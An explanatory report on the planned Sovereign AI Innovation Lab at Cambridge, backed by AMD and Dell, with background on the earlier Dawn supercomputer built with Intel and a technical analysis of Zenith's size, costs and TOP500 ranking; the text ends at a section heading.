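# The Sovereign AI Innovation Lab at Cambridge, supported by AMD and Dell

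## What was announced in June 2026

The Sovereign AI Innovation Lab (SAIL) is a planned centre at the University of Cambridge for researchers, hospitals, public bodies and companies to develop, test and use artificial intelligence systems. Two American companies support it: AMD, which designs computer chips, and Dell Technologies, which builds the servers those chips go into. The three partners announced the plan on 10 June 2026. The university's Research Computing Service, which runs Cambridge's supercomputers, is due to host the lab.

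The plan came out on the day of the official launch of Zenith, a publicly funded supercomputer for scientific work with AI. Cambridge designed and runs Zenith, which uses AMD chips in Dell servers. Munson (2026) reports in *DSIT Minister attends launch of Cambridge Zenith AI Supercomputer*, an article for the university's news service, that more than 80 guests came to the Ray Dolby Centre in Cambridge. The vice-chancellor, Deborah Prentice, welcomed AMD's chair and chief executive, Lisa Su, and James Frith, the minister for digital government at what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Steve Young, who heads Dell in Britain, also spoke.

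Most of the event was about Zenith. Frith's published statement covers only Zenith. Munson describes the lab in two sentences, and Prentice and Paul Calleja, who directs the Research Computing Service, mention it in passing. Munson also paraphrases Calleja's explanation of how the projects fit together: Zenith provides national capability, a second machine called Sunrise serves fusion energy alone, and SAIL "creates a pathway for sustained technology development and impact".

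So the lab is an organisation, or an intention to form one, rather than a third supercomputer. Its value depends on what it will let people do that they could not already do by applying for time on Zenith.

### The partners

The lab depends most on the Research Computing Service, which hosts it and runs the machines around it. According to the University of Cambridge's *Research Computing Services* page, the department designs and runs computing and storage for the university, for researchers elsewhere in Britain and for selected industrial partners. It also offers research software engineering (making scientists' programs run well on large machines) and secure research platforms, which matter here because much of the plan for SAIL concerns software and confidential records. After the launch, the department's staff wrote in the University of Cambridge's *Zenith* news item that Zenith had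 taken them 18 months of intense work. They described the new systems as part of a national capability running "from compute, to application, to deployment", but gave no details of the lab they are to host.

AMD sells ordinary processors called EPYC and AI chips called Instinct. Its larger rival in AI chips is Nvidia, and most AI software was developed on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. AMD's alternative is ROCm, the software that lets programs use its AI chips. Dell fits such chips into servers and delivers working racks of them. According to the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026), AMD supplied the accelerators for the machine that became Zenith, Dell integrated them, and StackHPC, a small British company, supplied the software that ties the system together. Nobody has published a similar breakdown of roles for SAIL.

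AMD has a commercial reason to support a lab like this. A hospital or agency that has learned to run its models on AMD hardware can buy that hardware later, while one that has only used CUDA would have to pay to convert its programs. The public shares this interest up to a point, since a buyer with only one possible supplier bargains badly. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made a version of this argument in January, saying that the Cambridge investment strengthened Britain's resilience by varying the technology its national computing relies on.

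### Some computing terms

An accelerator, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Accelerators do most of the computation in modern AI. A node is one server in a supercomputer, and each of Zenith's nodes has eight accelerators and two ordinary processors.

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, by running data through it repeatedly. Inference is the use of the finished model. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word) of training text, while inference takes about two per parameter for each token the model handles. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² calculations, or some 11,700 hours on an accelerator that sustains 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A thousand-token answer from the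 same model takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ calculations, three billion times fewer. But inference continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model, and often a person is waiting for the reply.

Engineers give a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number of calculations per second on numbers with a decimal point. The figure means little without the precision, which is how many bits each number has. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Small rounding errors add up over the many repeated steps in simulations of weather or hot plasma, so these simulations mostly need 64 bits. Neural networks work well enough with less precise numbers, which chips can process much faster.

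Published speeds for the British machines can mislead because they are measured at different precisions. Dell's *Building the UK's Fusion AI Supercomputer* gives the speed of Sunrise as 6.76 exaflops, or 6.76 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, without stating the precision. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* gives 216 petaflops, or 0.216 exaflops, for Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine that is Britain's most powerful public supercomputer. The Isambard-AI figure is for 64-bit arithmetic and the Sunrise figure is for the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, so Sunrise is not 31 times as fast as Isambard-AI, even though its published figure is 31 times as large.

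"Sovereign AI" is the loosest of these terms. It roughly means AI that a country can keep building, running and governing without another state's permission. People disagree about how much of the technology the country must own to do that. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, reports Narayan's view that a country needs enough leverage to make its own choices but doesn't need to own every layer.

### The AI Research Resource

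Zenith belongs to a national programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives British researchers and small companies free time on publicly funded AI supercomputers. AMD's announcement of the lab mistakenly refers to it as the university's own. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page lists two machines, Zenith and Isambard-AI, and nine partners, including AMD, Dell, Nvidia, Intel and the computer maker HPE. AMD and Dell were therefore already involved in Britain's public AI computing before the lab was announced.

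The programme also matters to SAIL because it is already open to would-be users. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public agency that funds research, sets out the terms of the simplest route in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Applicants may ask for up to 10,000 GPU hours on either machine, which they must use within three months, and the award includes no money. That is enough to run one eight-accelerator node continuously for 52 days, a little less than the 7-billion-parameter model above would need but ample for adapting a model that somebody else has trained.

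One member of the programme's staff assesses each application for novelty, likely outputs and fit with government priorities, and staff then sort the applications into three tiers. If top-tier applicants request more computing than is available, staff choose among them partly by lottery and favour first-time users. Successful applicants should be able to start computing about a month after applying. Subsidy law also caps the value of free computing a company can receive as a share of its project's eligible costs. The cap is 70% for a small firm doing industrial research and 25% for a large firm doing experimental development, which is closer to a product.

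These arrangements suit fixed-term research projects, but not a hospital that wants a tool to be available every weekday for five years, or a public body that does not yet know how it would use an accelerator. If SAIL adds something of its own, it will most likely be by serving users like these.

### What the lab is to do

The University of Cambridge gives the lab three tasks: integrating new AI technologies, setting up test environments that it calls "real-world", and supporting a British environment of open-source software for AI. AMD's announcement of the same day (AMD, 2026) describes the lab as a place where organisations can "evaluate, develop and deploy" advanced AI, and lists five kinds of deployment the lab will explore. Neither partner gives examples, so the illustrations below are only plausible interpretations.

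Integrating a new technology means taking a newly released chip, network or storage system and making it work with real programs in a running cluster. Manufacturers' figures describe ideal conditions. A climate group whose program has always run on Nvidia chips wants to know how long converting it to AMD would take, whether the answers would still agree to enough decimal places and how fast the converted program would run. If the group could find this out in a fortnight at SAIL, with an AMD engineer in the room, it would avoid an expensive mistake, and AMD would learn where its software fails.

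A test environment copies, more or less faithfully, the place where a tool will be used. Suppose a hospital is considering software that marks suspicious areas on scans. It could test the software at SAIL on several thousand old scans with the names removed, using the same record system as its radiologists, to learn whether it slows down under heavy use or fails on images from an older scanner. The test would catch problems that a score on a published test set does not show, but the software would still have to meet medical device rules before it could be used on patients. Cambridge's phrase "real-world" could also mean trials inside working hospitals, which would be much harder to deliver.

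The open-source software environment is the least clearly defined of the three tasks. Cambridge says only that the lab will "support" it, which could mean writing code, paying others to maintain it, or offering a help desk. Open-source software has code that anyone may read, change and pass on. An AI system needs many layers of software, including the drivers that operate the chips, the scheduler that shares out the machine, and the programs that train models and serve their answers. A public body that had a ready-made open-source set of these, with British engineers who understood it, could move its work between machines and would not depend on one company's licence.

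The first and broadest of the five items on AMD's list is training and inference. For a laboratory, training at SAIL might mean adapting an existing language model to the vocabulary of materials chemistry. For a public body, inference is more pressing than training. Supercomputers usually run jobs from a queue, which suits a physicist whose job can wait overnight but not a caseworker who needs an answer while a member of the public is on the telephone. Somebody would have to set hardware aside for such a service and keep it running.

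Scientific foundation models come next. Developers train a foundation model once, at great expense, on a large and varied body of data, and others then adapt it to particular tasks with far less data of their own. In science the data might be decades of weather records, protein sequences, or tissue images. A small hospital with 300 cases of a rare tumour could not train a useful model from scratch, but it might well adapt one already trained on images from many hospitals. At the launch, Sarah Burge of the Cambridge Cancer Centre said that this sort of work needs more computing power than the National Health Service (NHS) has access to.

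Simulation-assisted AI combines simulation and AI, which need different levels of arithmetic precision. An engineering group might run a thousand slow, exact simulations of a cooling system and train a network to predict their results. The group could then use the network to search a million designs in an afternoon, and check the best twenty with exact simulations. Only the simulations need 64-bit arithmetic. Zenith's designers intended it to serve both the simulation and AI communities on a single machine. Of the five items, this one follows most directly from what Cambridge already has.

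A trusted research environment is a secure computing space where approved researchers analyse sensitive data without removing it. Staff typically check each table or chart before it leaves. Hospitals are familiar with this arrangement for statistics, but AI complicates it because a trained model is itself an output and can memorise parts of its training data. Staff can check a table for a patient's identity in minutes, but how to check several billion parameters is an unsolved technical problem. A lab that worked out a defensible procedure would be valuable to health research. A simpler difficulty is that the accelerators and the secure data have to be in the same place.

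The last item, secure public-sector AI services, is the furthest from research. A council might want a model to summarise letters that mention debts, illnesses and home addresses without sending them to a commercial service abroad. A system at Cambridge could do this work, or it could be a template for one that the council ran itself. AMD does not say which. The difference is large, since in the first case a university department would supply daily public services and have to deal with weekend staffing and liability for errors.

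### Two accounts of the same lab

The two founding announcements appeared on the same day. They agree on the outline but differ on several points relevant to what the lab will become.

| | AMD | University of Cambridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | "plans to establish" a lab | "a new Cambridge-led public-private initiative" |
| Leadership | Cambridge hosts; no word on who leads | Cambridge leads; AMD and Dell support |
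| Strength of promise | "can serve", "is expected to support", "will explore" | "will integrate", "create", "support" |
| Technology | AMD platforms, ROCm, cloud-native software | "novel AI technologies", no maker given |
| Openness | "open and interoperable" infrastructure | "open-source" software environment |
| Fields in one list only | public services, national-scale AI initiatives | energy |
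| The word "sovereign" | only in the lab's name | also of the infrastructure |

Leading the lab would mean deciding what it works on, whereas hosting it would only mean providing rooms, accounts and electricity. If Cambridge leads, the "novel AI technologies" could include chips from Nvidia, Intel or a British start-up, and the lab could publish a comparison unfavourable to AMD. If the lab is a place built on AMD platforms, as AMD describes it, the new technologies are presumably AMD's next ones. In that case the lab could still be useful, but it would be a poor source of neutral advice on what a hospital should buy.

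The difference between "open" and "open-source" is smaller, but it would matter in a contract. Infrastructure can be open because its parts follow published standards and work with other makers' parts (that is, they are "interoperable"), even if some of the code is closed. Cambridge's term, "open-source", is therefore the stronger commitment. AMD bases its case for the lab on flexibility and "long-term choice", and mentions sovereignty only in the lab's name. The university calls the infrastructure sovereign, but neither it nor AMD defines the term.

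The private side of this "public-private" lab consists of AMD and Dell, and the public side is the university. Neither announcement lists a ministry, research council or NHS body as a member. DSIT and UKRI paid for Zenith, and a minister came to the launch. The government may also back SAIL, but neither partner has said so.

The evidence supports describing the lab as planned rather than established. AMD used "launch" in the headline of its announcement but described the lab as a plan in the first paragraph. Later reports differed in the same way. The IET, the professional body for engineers, wrote of "plans to establish" the lab, while Hazell, who works at the Bristol supercomputing centre, wrote that Zenith had launched alongside it, which a reader could easily take to mean that both were open.

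### What the partners have not published

Neither AMD nor Cambridge gave any of the following in June:

- a budget, or the size and kind of each partner's contribution
- a director, or a number of staff
- premises, or an opening date
- terms for who owns the results
- rules for who may use the lab, and at what price

Launch announcements often leave out such details, and some may be in agreements that the partners have signed but not released. Readers would still need them to judge how important the lab is.

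The most conspicuous gap is the lab's funding, because the neighbouring projects all have figures. The government put £36 million into the Cambridge expansion that produced Zenith, and £45 million into Sunrise. Two days before the lab's announcement, AMD (2026) said it would invest up to £2 billion in Britain over five years. In the same release, it described its work on Zenith and Sunrise but did not mention SAIL. The release therefore gives no basis for counting any of the £2 billion as the lab's budget, though some of it may go to the lab.

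"Supported by" can also mean very different things. A company may pay salaries for five years, lend chips that it wants back, send two engineers one day a week, or offer a discount on the next purchase. Paying salaries would give the lab its own staff and agenda, while a discount would be a sales arrangement with a research partner. If the lab has no hardware of its own, it will have to run on Zenith, whose time the public has paid for and UKRI allocates by the rules described above. SAIL's users would then need either to join the AIRR queue or to have a reserved share of the machine, and a reserved share would leave less for everyone else.

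Ownership will matter most when sensitive data are involved. For example, a model might be trained on NHS records on a Cambridge system, with AMD engineers tuning the code. The hospital trust would have supplied the data, the university the computing and the scientists, and AMD some of the software. Any of them might want to license the result, and the engineers would certainly keep what they learned about making such models run fast. A fair agreement is possible, and hospitals would be wise to see it before they send any data.

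In their June announcements, AMD and Cambridge described the kinds of user they hope for but gave no rules for access and no contact for small firms that want to take part. AIRR, by contrast, has a full set of access rules, which cover who may apply, how much they get, how long they wait, and how subsidy law treats companies.

### The lab since June

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the lab had opened, and no partner had announced a director, a first project or a result. This is weak evidence of trouble, since six months is not long for a university and two large companies to settle a contract. But descriptions of SAIL's work can still only cover what it may do.

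In late August, the June launch was still the top news item on the front page of the Research Computing Service, which is SAIL's host, but the page didn't mention SAIL anywhere else. The department listed an older lab as its own, the Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab, which Dell sponsors and in which Intel, AMD's competitor, is a partner. The University of Cambridge describes that lab as industry-funded. The department has not explained whether SAIL will replace the older lab, absorb it or run beside it.

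Dell appears to have issued no separate statement about SAIL. Its article on its Cambridge work covers Sunrise and doesn't mention the lab, but Dell wrote it before Sunrise's June start, so the omission means little. Zenith has moved into regular service. On 15 October 2026, UKRI replaced Dawn, Zenith's predecessor, with Zenith in the AIRR guidance.

In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT, the department whose minister had attended the launch. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, whose staff now help UKRI judge applications for time on Zenith. The Government Digital Service, which modernises public services, went to the department for culture and media. No ministry had publicly sponsored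 SAIL, but the lab's plan ranges from scientific computing to secure services for public bodies, which are now the responsibility of different ministers.

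## Dawn: the earlier Cambridge partnership with Intel and Dell

Cambridge has hosted a lab of this kind before. In June 2020 the university, Dell and Intel launched the Open Exascale Lab to test technology for the next generation of supercomputers. It later became the Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab, and in 2023 it produced Dawn, a supercomputer built with Intel accelerators and the first machine in Britain's AI Research Resource. By January 2026 the university had turned to AMD for its next supercomputer. SAIL has no record yet, so the earlier partnership is the closest thing to evidence of how such a lab turns out.

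### The Open Zettascale Lab

Exascale computers perform 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and zettascale computers perform a thousand times as many. Dell Technologies (2020) presented the lab as a place where technology companies and experts would work together on exascale machines, using Dell servers with Intel chips. The Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab lists Pembroke College, Cambridge, as a fourth founding partner. In a customer case study, Intel (2022) described the work more modestly, saying the lab aimed to find out what makes very large computers hard to use and fix those problems as far as possible with open standards and open-source software.

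The Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab started with five themes: energy efficiency, ordinary Ethernet networking, storage, Intel's oneAPI programming tools, and Scientific OpenStack, the cloud software through which researchers use the machines. The lab promised on its website "a regular series of projects, publications and technical resources" as evidence of progress. The site's front page mostly features training, with oneAPI workshops, an introduction to supercomputing and a series of films made with Dell.

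Before they founded the lab, the three main partners had built the Data Accelerator, a fast storage system that kept Cambridge's processors from waiting for data. It held about 500 terabytes on 24 servers. In June 2019 it ranked first in the IO-500, a list of supercomputer storage systems, with nearly double the performance of the runner-up. Dell then sold a tested version to other customers. AMD and Dell probably now have a similar exchange in mind, in which the university gets a faster machine and the supplier gets a product to sell.

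None of these accounts gives the earlier lab's budget or each partner's share of it. Omitting these figures, as SAIL's announcement also does, is therefore normal for Cambridge, and the earlier lab still delivered a large machine.

### The machine and who paid for it

The government announced Dawn on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to Intel's launch statement (Intel, 2023), each of Dawn's Dell servers has two Intel Xeon processors and four Data Center GPU Max Series accelerators. Dawn has 256 servers, for a total of 1,024 accelerators.

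On Linpack, the 64-bit test behind the TOP500 ranking, Dawn reached 19.46 petaflops, or 36% of its theoretical peak of 53.85. The test solves one set of simultaneous equations. Dawn's set had about 3.9 million unknowns, which takes some 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or 35 minutes at the measured speed. TOP500's *Dawn* page ranks the machine 40th in the world in November 2023 and 92nd two years later, after newer machines had overtaken it. Isambard-AI in Bristol is about 11 times as fast on the same test.

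Intel and Cambridge called Dawn the fastest AI supercomputer in Britain, based on the lab's own comparison of theoretical 16-bit speeds rather than a measured AI workload. *Breaking Dawn*, Data Center Dynamics' account of a visit in 2024, casts doubt on the claim because Dawn's Linpack result only matched that of ARCHER2, an older national machine in Edinburgh, and Intel did not seem to have published performance figures at the precision used for AI.

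According to Data Center Dynamics, Intel and Dell offered to pay for this entire first phase. Paul Calleja of the Research Computing Service called the arrangement "a win-win" because the companies got their technology into use and the government got access to an innovative system. But Intel's launch statement mentions additional investment from UKRI, and UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* includes the Cambridge machine in a £300 million public programme. Perhaps the companies bought most of the hardware and public money covered the rest. None of the three sources gives an amount for Dawn. If the report of the offer is accurate, "supported by" has previously meant at Cambridge that suppliers were willing to fund an entire supercomputer.

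In a second statement, Intel (2023) said that Dawn went from concept to a Linpack run in under six months and that installation took less than four weeks. Opening it to users took longer. Slides from the University of Cambridge show that 16 of the 256 nodes were available at first, for seven invited research groups starting in December 2023. An Intel director had called Dawn "operational today" at the launch, but the minister Kanishka Narayan later told Parliament that it was not fully operational in July 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The AI Research Resource opened nationally only in July 2025, 20 months after Dawn's launch.

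### Intel's alternative to CUDA

Calleja told Data Center Dynamics that he chose Intel over Nvidia, the market leader, because he wanted more than one supplier for national computing and trusted Intel's commitment to open software. His rule of thumb was that Britain should spend two-thirds of its hardware money on the market leader and a third on developing alternatives. He also pointed out that big scientific programs last about 30 years and hardware about four, so a program tied to one maker's chips will outlast several generations of them.

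The software for this plan was oneAPI, Intel's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Programmers using it can write in SYCL, an open standard that extends C++, and compile the same program for Intel, Nvidia or AMD accelerators. The lab housed a oneAPI Centre of Excellence, which ran courses and showed researchers how to convert their CUDA programs. A free tool was supposed to do 80% to 90% of the conversion.

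Users had to do the remaining work. In *Running jobs on DAWN*, the University of Cambridge strongly recommended that they rebuild their software on Dawn's own nodes, even if it already ran on other Cambridge machines. Many AI researchers write in PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks. According to the university's *Dawn* guide to AI software, they had to load an Intel extension and direct their model and data to a device named "xpu" to use Dawn's accelerators. Programs in TensorFlow, another such toolkit, needed no changes. Julia, a scientific programming language, did not work correctly on the accelerators as of March 2024. These obstacles were small for a group with a software engineer, but a hospital team without one might well have given up.

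### What researchers did with Dawn

Dawn's first users worked mainly on simulation. In *The Rise of Dawn*, the University of Cambridge described fusion engineers modelling a power plant, a London group working towards computer models of individual patients' bodies, and climate scientists who wanted to use AI to represent detailed cloud physics at a global scale.

By January 2026, Dawn had supported more than 350 projects, according to the UK government. That number may be the total for Dawn and Isambard-AI, because Narayan repeated it straight after describing the two together in an answer to Parliament two weeks later, also on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pages. The number of projects also doesn't show how widely the benefits spread. *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*, in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, reports that Cambridge, Oxford and the three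 largest research universities in London accounted for 82% of early use of the national programme. Public bodies and small companies, which SAIL hopes to attract, can have accounted for only a small part of the remaining 18%.

The best-documented project concerns personalised cancer vaccines. Mutations in a tumour cause its cells to make abnormal protein fragments, some of which appear on the cell surface. A vaccine can train the patient's immune system to attack cells that carry those fragments. Choosing which fragments to include is difficult because a tumour may have many mutations, most of which would provoke no useful response, and a vaccine has room for only some.

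Lennard Lee and Michael Bryan at Oxford set out to train a model to make that choice. The Nuffield Department of Medicine, where they work, reports that they received 10,000 GPU hours on Dawn, or just under ten hours of the whole machine. They planned to use public tumour data and add their findings to the Oxford Neoantigen Atlas, an open database for vaccine researchers. Because the data were public, the project did not need the kind of secure environment that SAIL proposes for patient records.

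Lee later told The Queen's College, Oxford, in *Can AI accelerate a cancer vaccine*, that the approach had worked. The team had trained its system on more than two billion data points, and Lee estimated that analyses that once took six months now took about 72 hours. The faster analysis doesn't show whether the model picks better targets than existing methods, which has to be tested in the laboratory. The team has begun piloting laboratory tests of whether its predicted vaccines set off an immune response, and an AI agent called CIARA helps run them on robotic equipment under human supervision.

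The Medical Research Council, a public funder, is paying for the next stage, in which the team hopes to manufacture a vaccine designed by the system. Lee said that manufacturing often depends on organisations overseas. Researchers can therefore choose targets on a British supercomputer but may still need organisations abroad to make the treatment.

### The second phase, and Intel's change of course

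The partners had always described the 2023 machine as phase one. At the launch, Calleja said they aimed to deliver a second phase in 2024 with ten times the performance, "if taken forward". Data Center Dynamics reported that the government had promised £500 million for it.

That money never came. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that it said its predecessor had set aside no funds for. The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding* lists a further £500 million for the AI Research Resource among them. Public Finance's *Treasury cancels £1bn AI investment* adds that the programme had already received its first £300 million. Neither article mentions Dawn, but the £500 million matches the figure Data Center Dynamics gave for phase two, and it is hard to see how a machine of that size could have gone ahead without it.

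Meanwhile, Intel was abandoning the line of chips that Dawn used. Two CRN articles, *Intel To Sunset First-Gen Max Series GPU* and *How Intel's AI Chip Strategy Is Coming Into Shape*, cover most of what happened. *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach* (Meyer, 2025) covers the cancellation of Falcon Shores, and Intel itself describes the newest chip.

| Intel accelerator | Plan | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
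| Max Series | Simulation and AI; the chip in Dawn | Arrived in early 2023 after about two years of delays; Intel stopped selling it for new clusters by May 2024 |
| Rialto Bridge | Its successor, with samples due in mid-2023 | Intel cancelled it in March 2023 |
| Falcon Shores | A merger of the Max Series with Gaudi, Intel's separate line of AI chips, due in 2024 and then 2025 | Intel kept it as an internal test chip from January 2025 |
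| Jaguar Shores | The basis for complete racks of accelerators | Intel's January 2026 road map showed a "Shores" line with no "Jaguar" in the name |
| D-series (Crescent Island) | Inference in ordinary air-cooled servers | Intel published technical details in October 2026 |

Intel had cancelled the direct successor to Dawn's accelerator eight months before Dawn's launch. Anyone planning a second phase in November 2023 was counting on either Falcon Shores or more of the same chip. Six months later, the Max Series was available only for existing clusters or ones already being built, according to ServeTheHome, the trade site that broke the story. Phase two might have qualified if Cambridge had ordered it in time.

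### Why AMD?

The cancelled funding can explain why no very large Intel machine followed Dawn, but not the choice of AMD, since the government could in principle have spent its £36 million in 2026 with any supplier.

Intel's retreat is a more plausible reason for the switch to AMD. When the government announced the AMD chips in January 2026, Intel had stopped selling the Max Series for new clusters about 20 months earlier, had cancelled Falcon Shores, and did not expect to give customers samples of Crescent Island until the second half of the year. Cambridge could hardly have bought a larger version of Dawn. However, the Research Computing Service's staff put the work on Zenith at 18 months, so it began around December 2024, a month before Intel cancelled Falcon Shores. The cancellation therefore cannot have prompted the project, but it could still have determined the choice of chips.

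This evidence is all circumstantial. In the UK government's announcement, Narayan justified the investment by saying researchers and start-ups lacked computing power, and named more varied technology as a further benefit. Two years earlier, Calleja had cited variety as a reason to choose Intel. Variety is a reason to buy from a company other than Nvidia, so it could support choosing either Intel or AMD. AMD may have won on price, performance, delivery date or availability, but the public record doesn't show which.

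### What Cambridge kept

Much survived the change from Intel to AMD. Cambridge still had its data centre, where the racks had water-cooled doors from the start, years before servers also needed water inside them. It also still had the staff who had installed an unfamiliar machine in a hurry and then helped other people use it. StackHPC's Scientific OpenStack wasn't tied to Intel, and StackHPC went on to supply Zenith's software. Dell stayed too, and had little to lose because it can put Intel's or AMD's accelerators in its servers. Tariq Hussain, who runs Dell's British public-sector business, praised "GPU diversity" when the chips were Intel's and welcomed AMD's in 2026.

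Cambridge's main loss was the chance to build on work specific to Intel. Dawn's Linpack run used Intel's compiler, mathematics library and message-passing software, and a move to AMD means replacing or retuning all three. Researchers who had adapted their PyTorch programs to "xpu" had to adapt them again, while those who had written in SYCL had less to redo. Years of design collaboration also lost much of their value once there was no next chip to influence.

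Dominic Daninger, an engineer at Nor-Tech, an American firm that builds systems with Intel parts, has seen this happen with several Intel products. After a year or two, he told CRN, "if it's not sticking, it's gone". Dawn's owners have some protection because Aurora, a US government supercomputer, contains more than 63,000 of the same accelerators, which gives Intel good reason to keep their software working. A small lab can't give AMD the same incentive on its own, so SAIL would benefit from a written commitment from AMD on how long it will maintain the software and supply spare parts, particularly if a hospital is to rely on the lab's work for longer than the four years that Calleja gives a generation of hardware.

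## Zenith: the national machine beside the lab

Neither AMD nor Cambridge has announced any hardware for SAIL, so its first users will probably work on Zenith, the supercomputer that replaced Dawn. Zenith's size and usage rules therefore put a rough limit on what SAIL could offer in its early years.

### From chip to machine

Zenith's accelerator, the AMD Instinct MI355X, has 16,384 small arithmetic units. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per tick of a 2.4-gigahertz clock, so together they can do 16,384 × 2 × (2.4 × 10⁹) = 78.6 × 10¹² calculations a second. This is 78.6 teraflops, AMD's rating for 64-bit numbers. Separate circuits handle the less precise arithmetic of neural networks much faster. AMD rates them at 2,517 teraflops for 16-bit numbers, 5,033 for 8-bit and 10,066 for 4-bit. It also quotes figures twice as high "with sparsity", where the chip skips zeros that fall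 in a regular pattern, but many programs can't take advantage of this.

Each accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, which matters as much as speed for many AI users. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it fits on one chip with room left for the text being processed. The chip has to read all the parameters from memory to produce each new token. At the memory bandwidth AMD quotes, 8 terabytes a second, each read takes 17.5 milliseconds, so a single user could get at most about 57 tokens a second. A service with many users can produce more tokens in total, because one read can serve a batch of users.

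Operators can also split an MI355X into as many as eight parts, each with 36 gigabytes of memory, and keep the users of each part separate. That might suit a lab running small models for several hospitals. Cambridge counts time on Zenith in whole-accelerator hours.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, the two ordinary processors in each node are 64-core AMD EPYCs, and anyone who requests one accelerator automatically gets 16 of the cores with it. The node is a Dell PowerEdge XE9785L, the liquid-cooled version of the XE9785, in which coolant runs through plates fixed to the chips. Air would struggle to cool the node because one MI355X can draw 1,400 watts, so the eight together give off up to 11.2 kilowatts of heat, slightly more than the power an electric shower uses.

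The nodes exchange data over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. TOP500 lists Zenith's version as NDR400, which carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second on each link. The links between accelerators inside a node are almost three times as fast, and an accelerator reads its own memory 160 times as fast. A job that runs on many nodes can therefore spend much of its time waiting for data unless its programmers are careful.

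TOP500 doesn't list the network's maker, but it is Nvidia, which bought the main InfiniBand company, Mellanox, in 2020. In the full June list, Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) name Nvidia as the maker of the same generation of InfiniBand in other machines, including Germany's JUPITER. The accelerators bring the variety that the minister for AI had praised, but the network that joins them still comes from Nvidia, the market leader. The choice of InfiniBand is a little surprising, because AMD promotes the MI355X for use with Ethernet, which many companies make, and Ethernet was one of the earlier Cambridge lab's research themes. A team in a hurry may have preferred InfiniBand for its long record in large machines.

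### How many accelerators?

The partners did not give a hardware total when they launched Zenith, and Cambridge's user guide describes only one node. Zenith's TOP500 entry allows a good estimate. For a machine of this type, the list's "cores" are the processor cores plus the accelerators' compute units. A Zenith node has 128 processor cores and eight MI355X accelerators with 256 compute units each, so it counts as 128 + 8 × 256 = 2,176 cores. The entry lists 156,672 cores, which is exactly 72 nodes, or 576 accelerators.

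This is an inference, but two other numbers in the entry support it. The first is the theoretical peak, 46.16 petaflops at 64 bits. The 576 accelerators would supply 45.27 of that, and the remaining 0.88 is 96 gigaflops for each of the 9,216 processor cores, a normal figure for a core of this kind. The second is the size of the Linpack problem, 4,644,864 unknowns. Its table of coefficients needs about 173 terabytes at eight bytes each, and the 576 accelerators have 178 terabytes in total (Cambridge gives the memory in gibibytes, which are 7% larger than gigabytes). The problem therefore nearly filled the accelerators' memory, which is how people usually size it to get the best score.

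But the test used 72 nodes, and the machine may have more. The Bristol machine's result, for example, came from 1,260 of its 1,362 nodes, according to Lockwood's *Isambard AI*. A stronger reason for caution is that Sunrise's entry matches Zenith's in every figure, although the AI speed that Dell publishes for Sunrise corresponds to 84 nodes at AMD's 4-bit rating. Two separate runs would be unlikely to agree to the last digit, so Cambridge most likely measured 72 nodes once and entered the result for both machines.

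The cost suggests that Zenith isn't much larger than this. Sunrise's £45 million for 84 nodes comes to about £540,000 a node. At that price, the £36 million for Cambridge would buy 67 nodes. The comparison is rough because some of either sum may have gone on storage or building work.

No official figure for Zenith's power draw has appeared either, and the TOP500 list leaves its power column blank. At full load, the 576 accelerators would draw up to 0.8 megawatts, not counting the processors, network and pumps. National Technology News gives 1.4 megawatts for Sunrise, which would scale down to 1.2 megawatts for 72 nodes of the same design.

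If Zenith has 576 accelerators and each sustains 10¹⁵ calculations a second (40% of its 16-bit peak), the whole machine would take about 20 hours to train the 7-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, a size that leading AI companies had reached by 2025, would take five and a half years. So Zenith can train specialised scientific models from scratch and adapt much larger ones, but Britain couldn't use it to build a rival to the leading commercial systems.

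### Where it ranks

Zenith reached 34.77 petaflops on Linpack, which ranked it 68th in the world in June 2026, one place below Sunrise. The run would have taken about 32 minutes. Zenith, which uses AMD hardware, reached 75% of its theoretical peak speed, compared with 36% for Dawn, Cambridge's Intel machine.

The two Cambridge machines were the first on the list with the MI355X, as AMD (2026) pointed out at the time. That made Cambridge an early customer and gave AMD a public result for a new chip. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux, a US Department of Energy machine with the same accelerator, entered the next edition, in November, at number 14. AMD now has a much larger MI355X customer than Cambridge. This helps Zenith's users, because a customer with more influence will also want faults in the chip's software fixed, but AMD now has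 less need of Cambridge to find those faults.

Zenith's rank cannot have changed much since June. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems in November, the fewest ever, so they can have pushed Zenith no lower than 95th. That limit doesn't account for upgrades to older machines.

### Six times as powerful as what?

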